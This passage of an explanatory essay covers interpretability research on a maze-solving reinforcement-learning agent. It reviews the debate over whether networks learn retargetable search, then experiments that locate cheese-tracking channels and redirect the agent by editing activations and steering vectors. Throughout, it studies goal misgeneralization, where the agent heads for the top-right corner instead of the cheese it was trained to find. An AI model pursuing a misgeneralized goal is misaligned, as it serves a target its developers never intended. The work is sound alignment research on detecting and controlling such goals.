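Wentworth's follow-up post partly changed Vendrov's mind. He called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument, and now found it substantially more likely that networks would learn something like A*, despite the extra computation. He was less persuaded by the argument from recursion, because it applies only to networks that can run the same part of themselves repeatedly. Transformers, the usual design for language models, process each word in a single pass through their layers. *Searching for Search* explains that such a network would have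 to learn a separate copy of a subroutine for each place it needed one, which makes a search that calls itself much less compact. The maze network also runs its layers once for each move.

Language models that write out long chains of reasoning reuse the same weights for every new word, so the argument from recursion is relevant to them. Writing out the reasoning may also put much of the search, including its current target, into text that developers can read without special tools.

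Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness. He believed gradient descent finds solutions that generalize because it is biased toward small weights, which isn't the same as a bias toward short descriptions. If the behaviour of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, had a short description, people should be able to compress it into a network 10 to 100 times smaller. In practice, they could shrink the network by about a factor of two before performance dropped sharply.

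Lucius Bushnaq, another alignment researcher, questioned this test. Bushnaq argued that a solution is much easier to find even if only half of a network's parameters are free to vary, and that this freedom may be spread across combinations of weights, so that nobody can simply delete half of them. Bushnaq also had unfinished mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly equivalent. Vendrov said that a proof of this would change his view.

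### What counts as search?

Part of the disagreement was over what "search" means. Vendrov uses it for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and the more candidates the process evaluates, the more search-like it is. A person who solves a hard problem by thinking about analogies and evaluating a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching by that standard, but is a central example under Wentworth's definition.

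Vendrov's test case was Gauss-Jordan elimination, the schoolbook method for solving several linear equations at once. It computes the answer directly, without considering wrong ones, so it seems strange to call it a search. Another reader complained that Wentworth's definition covers every way of solving a problem, even looking up the answer in a table. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Oliver Sourbut, who wanted to reserve the word "search" for processes that evaluate proposals, raised a case much like Vendrov's. Alex Turner, who later led the maze experiments, suggested the term "general-purpose planning", then worried that "planning" also had misleading associations.

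How easily a process can be retargeted depends much more on whether its goal is an input than on whether it considers many candidates. Gauss-Jordan elimination considers no candidates, but anyone can retarget it, in the sense that it will solve for any numbers on the right-hand side of the equations. Stockfish considers millions of candidates and is hard to retarget well. Even the thermostat, Vendrov's standard example of something that doesn't search, compares the room's temperature with a desired one that the owner can change. A network could therefore have a replaceable goal even if Vendrov's original view was right and the network contains no search, although Wentworth's method would then have to connect the new target to something other than a search.

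The researchers at Conjecture found that they couldn't define "search" precisely enough to test for it. In the most general sense, a search narrows many possibilities down to one that meets some standard, but a network that recognizes objects in pictures does this too, and nobody worries about its goals. A learned search also might not operate on whole plans. A chess player, for example, can look for threats, each of which rules out every plan that ignores it. If a network searched this way, an experimenter who looked inside it for candidate sequences of moves would find none.

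They were equally unsure what a target would look like. In A* it is the coordinates of a square, and in some game-playing programs it is a formula that scores positions. A network that has learned to search could represent its target in a form nobody has thought of, and it may not use its final target at all while it is working on an easier subproblem.

### What each side predicts

Despite the confusion over words, the two sides make different predictions about what an edit will do. On Wentworth's view, if an edit replaces the outermost target, the agent should pursue the new target about as competently as it pursued the old one. This should hold for a wide range of targets, including ones that training never rewarded, because the search either produces the heuristics it needs or already has heuristics that work for every goal.

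Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about whether good enough tools could retarget an adult human's search. Wentworth basically said yes, because people already take on arbitrary tasks. His example was a man known as Benito, whose job over a couple of years had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for the web forum LessWrong and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth added that someone with a single fixed target would be more single-minded than ordinary people are. Shah expected retargeting a human to fail, because people's habits are too closely fitted to the lives they lead.

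Shah's view and the Stockfish argument predict that retargeting will work only some of the time in a network that searches with specialized heuristics. Suppose the mouse in the nine-square maze uses the table of distances to 9 and has time to pick only six squares, counting the start, before it must move. If an experimenter changes its destination to 6, A* picks that square in time, but if the new destination is 1, A* runs out of time, even though 1 is closer to the start. The edit succeeds if the new target is on the way to the old one and fails otherwise. The mouse would find both squares if it had more time to search, or if it used straight-line distances instead of the table.

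If Vendrov's first view is right and the network is a bundle of heuristics, there may be no target to replace. An edit could still change the agent's behavior by triggering some of the heuristics, as a fake marker does to agent C in the corridor, and the agent would reach a new location when those heuristics happened to lead there. It should do worst when the route first leads away from that location, since a heuristic that approaches things would take it into a wall.

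A failed edit is harder to interpret, because it may have missed the network's representation of the target or replaced only part of it. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth expected the editing methods of the time to be unreliable, so many failures with crude tools would be consistent with his view. An edit that worked reliably for targets near the usual one but kept failing for the rest would be stronger evidence against his view, because we wouldn't expect an edit in the wrong place or format to work reliably for any target.

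## What does the maze agent pursue when nobody interferes?

Without intervention, the maze agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, and a few distances in the maze predict fairly well where it will go. Neither goal alone describes this behaviour, and an edit can only be judged by comparison with it.

### Training with the cheese near one corner

Langosco and colleagues trained the network, along with fourteen others, on a maze game that generates a new level from each random seed. The mouse starts in the bottom left of a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. The only reward is 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. For the network that Mini and colleagues mostly studied, the cheese was always on a random open square in the top-right 5 by 5 region. The regions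 for the other networks ranged from the corner square alone to 15 by 15.

Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 10 steps away was worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 9.90 and cheese 40 steps away was worth about 9.61. The agent therefore had only a slight incentive to hurry, and no incentive to go to the corner except to find cheese. By the end of training, the agent reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

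Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese in other parts of the maze. The network that had always found it on the corner square still went to the corner. The 5 by 5 network goes straight to the cheese in some mazes, but in others it passes the turning and continues toward the corner. In one maze it heads for the corner from a square only three north of the cheese. Occasionally it reaches neither. Its trips to the corner are another case of goal misgeneralization. Networks trained with larger regions found the cheese more often, but they still relied on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large.

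This agent seems to treat the corner as a destination, whereas the CoinRun agent only headed in a direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examined a pretrained maze network from the same project. In a maze with no cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of over 80%, which could just mean that it preferred going up. But in a maze where the path to the corner began with a step left, it went left with a probability of 96%. Each result comes from a single maze, but an agent that merely preferred up and right would also get stuck in dead ends far more often than this one does.

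The other thing the agent pursues may be something yellow rather than cheese, as with the mouse that Rajcic and Søgaard imagined. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Which distances predict the choice?

To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues ran the 5 by 5 network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept only the mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split, and dropped those with the cheese in the region where it appeared during training. That left 5,239 runs. The agent got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

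They tried to beat this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k))

Each x is a measurement of the maze, and a negative weight b means the agent is less likely to get the cheese when that measurement is larger. The weights were fitted on 80% of the mazes, and the predictions were tested on the rest.

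The analysis began with eleven measurements. Ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner, measured in a straight line or along the path. Six of the eleven beat 71.4% on their own. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right region, at 77.5%. All six had negative weights, so the agent was less likely to get the cheese when these distances were longer.

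Distances in a maze tend to be correlated, which makes the weights hard to interpret. The straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When two predictors have a correlation of r, the variance of each one's weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is about 4.65 here. Even the sign of a weight can be misleading. For example, a longer path from the cheese to the corner was associated with the agent reaching the cheese less often when Mini and colleagues used that measurement alone, but its weight became positive when they used all six measurements together.

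They therefore fitted the six-measurement model 2,000 times on different random splits of the data, and trusted only the measurements whose weights never changed sign. Three passed: the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. A model with only these three predicted 82.4% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 84.1% for all six. Mini and colleagues also tried leaving out one at a time:

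| Measurements in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without path distance, decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight-line distance, cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

Path distance looks unimportant in the table mostly because the straight-line distance to the cheese can stand in for it. Mazes that the researchers redrew by hand give better evidence that path distance matters. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became much less likely to take its first step toward the cheese. The first step is a better measure of the agent's preference than how often it gets the cheese, because the agent picks its actions at random according to their probabilities. A longer route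 gives it more chances to wander off, so it would get the cheese less often even if its preference hadn't changed.

The evidence that the straight-line distance to the cheese matters is much weaker. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce accuracy, and redrawn mazes gave mixed results. Turner later regretted that the team had emphasized this effect in an early post. The post is part of *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), a series Turner collected under the username TurnTrout.

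### Why would straight lines matter?

The network sees every wall in the maze, so it has all the information it needs to work out path distances. Suppose it valued the cheese at C and the corner at K, and discounted both by a factor γ per step. At the decision square it should turn toward the cheese if

C · γ^(steps to cheese) > K · γ^(steps to corner)

This rule doesn't use straight-line distance. Suppose both routes have the same lengths in two mazes, but the corridors fold so that the cheese is beside the corner in one maze and on the far side of the picture in the other. The rule gives the same answer for both, but the regression suggests that the real agent is more likely to go for the cheese in the first. Leaving out this effect of the distance from cheese to corner reduces the regression's accuracy the most.

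Peli Grietzer and Turner suggest that the agent responds to how much a maze resembles those it trained on. Whenever training rewarded a move toward the cheese, the cheese was close to the corner, and the agent was usually close to both when it had to choose between the two routes. The cheese might therefore influence the agent gradually less as a maze departs from that pattern. The network may also use more than one measure of distance, since the cheese was close by any measure in training.

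A single set of preferences could still explain much of this. Grietzer and Turner describe an agent that gains a little value on every turn for being near the corner, gains extra value while it shares a square with the cheese, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would most prefer cheese near the corner, because it would expect to stay there and keep gaining value from both. They doubted that this would predict the agent's behaviour in detail, but they hadn't tested it.

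### Networks with other training regions

Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on the thirteen networks with training regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each. In all thirteen, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner in a straight line, and when the walk to it from the decision square was longer. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was less consistent. Its weight was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, which is another reason to doubt that effect. The two networks with regions smaller than 3 by 3 never went after cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so there was nothing to predict.

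Even the 15 by 15 network sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese, though its training region covered the whole maze in many of the smaller mazes. Ulisse Mini trained new networks with the same design, and they behaved much like the original. So the mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking isn't specific to one training run. It appears across a range of training regions and weakens as the region grows.

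### Channels that push in one direction

In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, Jan Betley looked for where the 5 by 5 network represents its choice of direction. Betley compared the network's activations on two mazes that differed by a single wall, so the path to the cheese began with a step up in one and a step right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 differed greatly between the two mazes. The sum of its activations was high when the agent needed to go up and low otherwise. Channel 73 did the same for right, and other channels seemed to represent left, down or a pair of directions.

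When the cheese was in its training region, a high sum in channel 121 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. Betley moved the cheese out of that region and picked out decision squares where the sum was still high. At these squares, the agent went up about 95% of the time, even though the way to the cheese usually wasn't up. In the same test for channel 73, the agent went right 98% of the time. Going right was the way to the cheese in only 33% of cases, and the way to the corner in the other 65%.

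Betley also tested whether the agent uses channel 121. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the agent rarely needs to go up, zeroing the whole channel raised the rate at which it found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

Betley hypothesises that parts of the network each favour an action, some because it leads to the cheese and some because it leads to the corner, and that the last layers add up this support and choose the action with the most. The experiment supports the last step better than the rest. Any network that outputs "up" needs something near its output that favours up, whether it chose that action by search, by heuristics or by reading a stored goal. But the result does show that the mistake occurs before the last convolutional layer. By then, "up, toward the cheese" and "up, toward the corner" can be represented alike, and later layers process them the same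 way.

### One goal or several?

A reader of Betley's post pointed out that this was basically shard theory, and Betley agreed. Shard theory, which Turner helped to develop, holds that training builds many separate motivational circuits, or shards. Each shard is most active in situations like those where training reinforced it, and the agent's decision combines the outputs of the active shards. On this reading, the maze network has something like a cheese shard and a corner shard. The cheese shard is strongest when the cheese is near the agent and near the corner. Neither shard is the agent's single goal, but each might have a target that an experimenter could move.

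The rival description is that the network learned one wrong goal, "go to the top-right region", because doing so went along with reaching the cheese in training. Turner objected that it didn't, since an agent that went to the region and stopped would often have missed the exact square with the cheese and earned nothing. In all but the smallest mazes, the region has at least nine open squares, so any given square had the cheese in at most about one level in nine.

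This makes the network different from the usual case of a wrong goal that survives training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a goal can survive if training levels seldom distinguish it from the right one. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1 and the two goals require different behaviour in a proportion α of the levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If the cheese is on the corner square in 99% of levels, a pure corner-seeker loses at most 1% of the reward, and training may never correct it. In the 5 by 5 mazes, a pure corner-seeker would lose far more than that.

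Turner's argument rules out "go to the corner" as the only thing the network learned, but it doesn't rule out "go to the top-right region, then go to the cheese", which would have earned almost full reward in training. However, the network doesn't follow this compound rule in new mazes. It often turns toward the cheese long before it reaches the region. And when Trim and Grayston put the agent in the top-right corner of a maze with the cheese in the bottom left, it gave the move toward the cheese a probability of less than 10%.

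The shard reading therefore fits better than either simple goal, though almost any gradual change in behaviour can be described as shards that vary in strength. One commenter thought the mixture came from narrow training and an easy task, and predicted that slightly better training would produce a pure cheese-finder. They offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes after the same training. Turner would have been "somewhat surprised" by that, but thought that cheese on 25 squares scattered across the maze might produce something closer to a pure cheese-finder.

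### Does this network search?

The same commenter asked whether a larger network of this kind could learn an explicit route-finding method like A*. Turner thought this was basically ruled out without a substantial change of architecture, because search is very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring positions, and the network has a fixed number of convolutions. Halfway through the network, a pixel in the top-left corner can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel. The network also can't revisit a partial plan, since it runs through its layers once and then moves.

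Vendrov's exception for random mazes, however, gives some reason to expect a search, because training is more likely to produce one when a task has few shortcuts. Trim and Grayston saw a possible sign of a search in an early layer. Activations related to the mouse seemed to spread down the corridors from its position, as they would in a flood fill, a method that starts from one square and repeatedly marks the open squares next to those already marked. But they found the patterns fuzzy and in need of further investigation. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that any of their agents is a learned optimizer, and they note that goal misgeneralization doesn't require one.

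Solving mazes doesn't require comparing routes either. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a different convolutional network that applies the same layers repeatedly. This network appears to fill in any open square with only one open neighbour, unless that square is the start or the destination, and to repeat this until only the route is left. In a T-shaped maze with the mouse at the foot and the cheese at the end of the left arm, the right arm fills in from its tip to the junction. The method works for any destination without considering candidate routes. If the cheese moves to the right arm, the left arm fills in instead. Nobody has shown that the mouse's network does this, and with so few layers it could fill in only short dead ends unless it used some shortcut.

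"Retargeting the search" is therefore a doubtful name for what Mini and colleagues did to this network, and they write of retargeting the policy. An edit that sends the mouse somewhere new is evidence that the network has a target which other parts of it act on, but not that training produces a general-purpose search, as Wentworth assumes. We would also learn little about networks that do search from a failed edit here. We shouldn't expect an edit that imitates cheese to work every time, because this agent misses the real cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it has to choose.

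## How does changing a few activations send the agent to a new place?

About halfway through the maze network, several channels contain a rough map of where the cheese is. When Mini and colleagues set a high activation at a different point on this map, the agent often went to the matching place in the maze. How well this worked depended heavily on how far the place was from the agent's usual route to the top-right corner.

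### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Each of the 128 channels at this layer is a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The game draws every maze on a 25 by 25 grid of squares and fills the space around smaller mazes with wall, so each activation covers an area about one and a half squares wide and high. A 13 by 13 maze therefore takes up only about 8 by 8 activations in each channel. An experimenter can aim an edit at a small area of the maze, but not always at a single square.

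Grietzer found the first useful channel, channel 55, by looking through the channels that change when the cheese is removed from the picture. Its activations are around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere. Grietzer first tested it by setting the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. Mini and colleagues describe the effect as reliable but subtle. The agent pursued the cheese a little less, and its behaviour didn't otherwise seem to change.

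Grietzer and Turner then went through all 128 channels by eye. They picked out eleven "cheese-tracking channels", in which a patch of positive activations moves when the cheese moves: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

Such channels are unsurprising, since a convolutional filter that responds to cheese-coloured pixels will produce a patch wherever the cheese is. The patches alone don't show that later layers use them. A search by eye may also miss channels where the cheese's position is hard to see, for example because it only slightly changes activations that mostly reflect the walls.

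### Borrowing activations from another maze

If the eleven channels affect the agent only by passing on the position of the cheese, it shouldn't matter which maze their activations come from, as long as the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, which means replacing some of a network's activations with the ones it computes for a different input.

For each maze, the researchers generated a second maze with different walls but the cheese in the same position. They ran the network on the second maze and saved the activations of the eleven channels. Then they ran it on the first maze, replaced the activations of those eleven channels with the saved values, left the other 117 channels alone, and let the later layers finish the computation. For comparison, they did the same with second mazes that had the cheese somewhere else.

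In 200 mazes, replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. So the later layers use these channels, largely for the position of the cheese. If that were their only use, the 11% should be close to zero, so the channels probably also carry other information that weakly affects the agent.

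The 40% measures how often resampling changes the agent's likeliest action, not how often it sends the agent somewhere new. Resampling removes the real cheese's position from the eleven channels as well as adding a new one, so an agent that would have turned toward the cheese may carry on to the corner instead, which counts as a change. The likeliest action may also stay the same even if the channels do what the hypothesis says, because the new position may be down the same branch as the old one, or in a part of the maze where the agent would ignore real cheese too. To judge the 40%, we would need to know how often moving the real cheese in the same mazes changes the action.

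The examples that Mini and colleagues show suggest that borrowed activations can redirect the agent, but not always to where the cheese was in the maze they came from. When that maze had cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went there. When it had cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

In a second measurement, Mini and colleagues compared the agent's action probabilities with and without resampling at every open square in 30 mazes, then averaged the differences. As a control, they resampled eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

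| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese changes the effect of resampling by 0.38 percentage points for the cheese-tracking channels and almost not at all for the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of the effect for the cheese-tracking channels remains when the cheese stays in the same place. That remaining effect is also larger than either figure for the random channels, which weren't supposed to have anything in common. Turner thought the results were a bit weaker than they should have been if the hypothesis were right. Some individual mazes fit the hypothesis much better. In one, the averages were 0.2% with the cheese in the same place and 1.3% with the cheese elsewhere.

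Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's actions. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the action probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with the cheese elsewhere. For channel 52, which they chose at random, both figures were 0.06%.

The average also ignores how the changes are distributed. In a maze with 100 open squares, an average of 1.26% could mean that the probabilities shift by 1.26 percentage points at every square, which would hardly affect the agent's route. Or they could shift by 63 points at two squares and not at all elsewhere, which might send the agent down a different branch. One reader suggested giving more weight to the squares where the agent spends most of its time. The test at decision squares partly solves this problem because it covers only squares where a change matters, and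 the contrast between the two conditions is much larger there.

### Writing in a new target

Resampling the eleven channels replaces 2,816 activations, but the project's best-known edit changes only one. The experimenter chooses a place in the maze, finds the matching position in channel 55, and sets the activation there to +5.5 at every step. In the successful examples, the agent ignores the real cheese and follows the corridors to the chosen place.

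The value of 5.5 is about nine times what real cheese usually produces in this channel. Mini and colleagues tried a range of values in a single maze and kept one that worked well. A value near 0.6 might be too weak because the other ten channels still show the cheese in its real position.

Mini and colleagues note that the agent might have used the position of the cheese to work out where the top right was. If so, an edit that made one channel show the cheese on the left while another showed it on the right might have ruined the agent's ability to solve mazes. In their examples it could still find its way, which is some evidence that an experimenter can change where this agent goes without damaging its ability to navigate.

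The edit specifies a target by its position in a grid, much as agent B's register specifies one by the number of a square. An experimenter can specify any place in the maze this way, to within a square or so. So if the edit fails for some places, it isn't because the channel can't represent them.

Mini and colleagues also tried setting every activation in channel 55 to −0.2 except the one at the target, which they set to +5.6. This redirected the agent about as well as changing a single activation did. The main side effect was that the real cheese attracted the agent slightly less, presumably because they had erased the patch that marked the cheese.

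So the positive activations seem to have most of the effect on where the agent goes, and the network's design helps to explain why. The next block of layers begins by turning every negative number into zero, so it treats −0.2 and −2 the same. Negative values can still reach later layers, because the network adds the block's input to its output. But the values far from the cheese depend on walls and other features that differ from maze to maze, and replacing those values had little visible effect on the agent. The team didn't know how the later layers turn a high activation in one place into a step in the right direction.

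The cheese-tracking channels aren't interchangeable. An edit to channel 88 has nearly the same effect as one to channel 55, but an edit to channel 42 affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each activation contributes to the output, and found evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. Grietzer interprets this to mean that each channel starts a slightly different computation, which favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. If this is right, the eleven channels are more like separate triggers that share a format than copies of one register.

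### Scoring the edits

To compare edits across many mazes, Mini and colleagues needed a score for each target. They used the normalized path probability:

P = [ π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}) ]^(1/t)

Here s₀ is the starting square, t is the number of steps on the direct route to the target, a_i is the action the route requires at step i, and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the agent takes it. For a three-step route with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.405 and the score is its cube root, about 0.74.

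The root puts short and long routes on the same scale. An agent that takes the right action with probability 0.8 at every step scores 0.8 whether the target is two or forty steps away.

Mini and colleagues took 100 mazes, removed the cheese to make the results less variable, and edited activations to target each open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. They also tried an edit of +2.3 to seven channels they called effective. Editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when they used larger values in the single channel.

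With no cheese in the maze, these edits had to overcome only the agent's attraction to the corner. The scores therefore don't measure how often an edit would draw the agent away from real cheese.

A score of 0.695 is also for a single step, so it seems better than it is. If the agent takes the right action with probability 0.695 at every step, it has about a 16% chance (0.695⁵) of completing a five-step route without a mistake, and less than a 0.1% chance for a twenty-step route.

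| Steps on the route | Faultless run at 0.647 per step | Faultless run at 0.695 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 16% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.07% |

The gain of 0.048 in per-step probability from editing eleven channels also compounds, making a faultless twenty-step run about four times as likely.

These percentages understate the agent's chance of eventually arriving, because they count a run as a failure if the agent pauses once or takes one wrong step. Suppose the agent is in a corridor twenty steps from its target and moves toward it with probability 0.695 at each step. It is certain to arrive eventually, though almost never without a pause or a wrong step. If it does nothing the rest of the time, it takes about 29 steps on average, and if it steps backward instead, it takes about 49.

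The opposite can happen at low scores. If the agent moves toward the target with probability 0.3 and away from it with probability 0.7, it needs about 21,000 steps on average to get ten squares down a corridor, so in practice it never arrives. Whether the agent is more likely to go forward than back matters more than the size of the score.

The score also makes the edits look better than they are, for two reasons. It doesn't measure whether the agent stops at the target. The unedited agent already scores well on squares along the path to the top-right corner, because it passes through them, so part of the 0.647 average isn't due to the edit.

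The other weakness is that a route can score well because most of its steps are easy, even if the rest are hard. Every direct route begins at the agent's starting square, so it usually follows the top-right path for a while before it branches off. Suppose the agent takes the right action with probability 0.95 at each of ten steps on the path, and with probability 0.4 at each of five steps down a side branch. The score is about 0.71, higher than the average for the eleven-channel edit. But the agent usually fails to turn into the branch when it first gets there, and if it does turn, it will probably come back out.

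### Where the edits fail

The edits work worst on squares far from the top-right path. Mini and colleagues averaged the scores for the seven-channel edit at each distance from this path. The average was about 0.9 for squares on the path and fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The results are noisier at long distances because only large mazes have squares that far away.

The researchers also divided each score by the unedited agent's score for the same square, to separate the effect of the edit from the agent's usual habits. The average ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit made the agent more likely to follow the direct route even to remote squares. But a higher score doesn't always mean the agent will reach the square. If an edit doubles the score for a 25-step route from 0.1 to 0.2, the agent becomes 33 million times as likely to follow the whole route without a mistake,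 but the chance is still only about 3 in 10¹⁸.

How easily the agent can be retargeted also varies between mazes. Mini and colleagues generated three mazes at random and showed all of them, rather than picking the most impressive. Retargeting was hard in one and seemed easier than usual in another, larger maze. The larger maze was misleading, because in the later analysis of 100 mazes the average score fell as the mazes got bigger. Mini and colleagues also applied edits that had worked in one maze to others of the same size, and in some of these the agent's most likely path didn't change at all.

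A reader asked how often the team could send the agent to the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes, with the real cheese still in the top right. Turner hadn't run the experiment but, from a general sense of how the edits behaved, estimated 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, using around eleven activations.

If that guess is roughly right, the difference between the two corners is odd, because they are mirror images, equally far in a straight line from the start and from the top-right corner. But the network's design treats up and right differently. Mini and colleagues explain that it has 15 outputs for its five actions, including three for right and only one for up. This might have made the network lopsided, or it might have become so by chance. In the first maze they edited, the team also had the impression that the edit worked reliably in the top half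 and less well in the bottom half.

Some of these failures are expected, because even without an edit the agent is less likely to go for cheese that is far from the corner. An edit that perfectly imitated cheese should therefore fail in many of the same places. To find out how much of the problem comes from the edit, we need to compare it with real cheese.

### Why does real cheese work better?

For comparison, Mini and colleagues put real cheese on each square in turn, without editing the activations, and calculated the same score. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did.

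They conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find. Real cheese is in the image the agent sees, so it can influence the agent through every channel, while an edit can do so only through the channels it changes. If the eleven channels carried everything that later layers use to pursue the cheese, writing a target into all eleven should attract the agent about as strongly as real cheese in the same place. It doesn't, so some of the cheese's influence probably reaches the later layers through other channels.

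In Grietzer's first check, the agent still pursued the cheese when channel 55 was all zeros, which also suggests that the information is spread out. The language model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied had a similar redundancy.

The edits may also have fallen short because they were crude. Real cheese produces a patch of activations in each channel, and these patches may differ in size and strength. The eleven-channel edit instead sets a single point in each channel to +1.0. Later layers might respond more weakly to this than to the patterns produced by real cheese in training, even if no other channels mattered.

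An experimenter could test the two explanations by putting real cheese on the target square, saving the complete activations of the eleven channels, and copying them into a run on the same maze without cheese. If the agent then went to the target as readily as it goes to real cheese, the problem would be the crude edit. If it was still less likely to go there, the rest of the attraction would have to come through the other 117 channels, though the crude edit could still be part of the problem.

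Undiscovered circuits would matter more when the real cheese is still in the maze. If an experimenter edits only some of the channels that attract the agent to the cheese, the others still draw it toward the old target, and the edit has to outweigh their effect. Changing the number in agent B's register, by contrast, replaces the old target entirely. Engineers retargeting a larger network would also have to outweigh the old target if the network stored it in many places and they found only some of them.

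Better tools could fix only some of the failures. If real cheese on a square attracts the agent but an edit doesn't, finding the missing channels or writing a more realistic pattern might be enough. But the agent ignores real cheese on some squares, and even a perfect imitation would fail there.

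## Do the edits change what the agent seeks or what it sees?

Most of the evidence suggests that the edits change what the network registers in the maze, and that the agent then responds much as it would if the maze had actually changed. When an experimenter raises an activation in channel 55, the mouse may have a new destination, or it may be heading for cheese that isn't there, as agent C in the corridor heads for a fake marker. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart in this network because during training it had little use for the cheese's position except to go there.

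Much of the evidence comes from steering vectors, which Mini and colleagues tried before they found the cheese-tracking channels.

### Subtracting the cheese

A steering vector is the difference between a network's activations for two inputs. To make a cheese vector, the experimenter puts the mouse on its starting square, runs the network once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and subtracts:

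cheese vector = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

Here A stands for all 32,768 activations at the layer that contains the cheese-tracking channels. The mouse then moves through the maze with the cheese still in the picture, and at every step the experimenter changes the activations:

new activations = A(maze, cheese, current square) + α × cheese vector

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector and setting it to 1 adds it. Mini and colleagues tried other values, which made little difference.

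Suppose the layer had only two activations, and that on the starting square they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). Subtracting it on that square gives (0, 2), so the network behaves exactly as if the cheese were gone. If the mouse then moves and the activations become (0, 0), subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), which may differ from what the network would compute there without the cheese. If it would compute (0, −1), the edit has subtracted too much from the first activation.

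Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of stepping toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The agent became much more likely to take the path to the top-right corner, but hardly more likely to stand still or turn back. So it could still navigate, but the cheese had much less influence on where it went.

Any large disturbance might stop the agent from seeking the cheese, so the team also tried adding random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector. The agent's most likely moves then no longer formed a sensible route to anywhere. The cheese vector's effect therefore depends on its particular pattern.

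### A motivation or a place?

The team first thought they might be raising or lowering a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding the vector should have made the agent seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze should have worked in any other.

Adding the vector did almost nothing. In half the mazes, the agent already had at least an 81% chance of stepping toward the cheese, which left little room for an increase, but the other half had more room. A vector from one maze also had no effect in a maze with the cheese somewhere else. It did work in a maze with different walls and colours if the cheese was in the same place, and often if it was within two squares of that place in each direction. This tolerance isn't surprising, since each activation covers an area about one and a half squares wide.

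Grietzer suggested that the vector changes whether the network sees cheese at one particular place. Subtracting the vector would signal "nothing here", while adding it would signal "definitely cheese here", which would make little difference if the network already sees the cheese.

If this is right, subtracting the vector should have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, the agent's action probabilities were practically the same either way. In a third they clearly differed. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but doesn't fully explain it. They give no average over many mazes, so we don't know how common the exceptions are.

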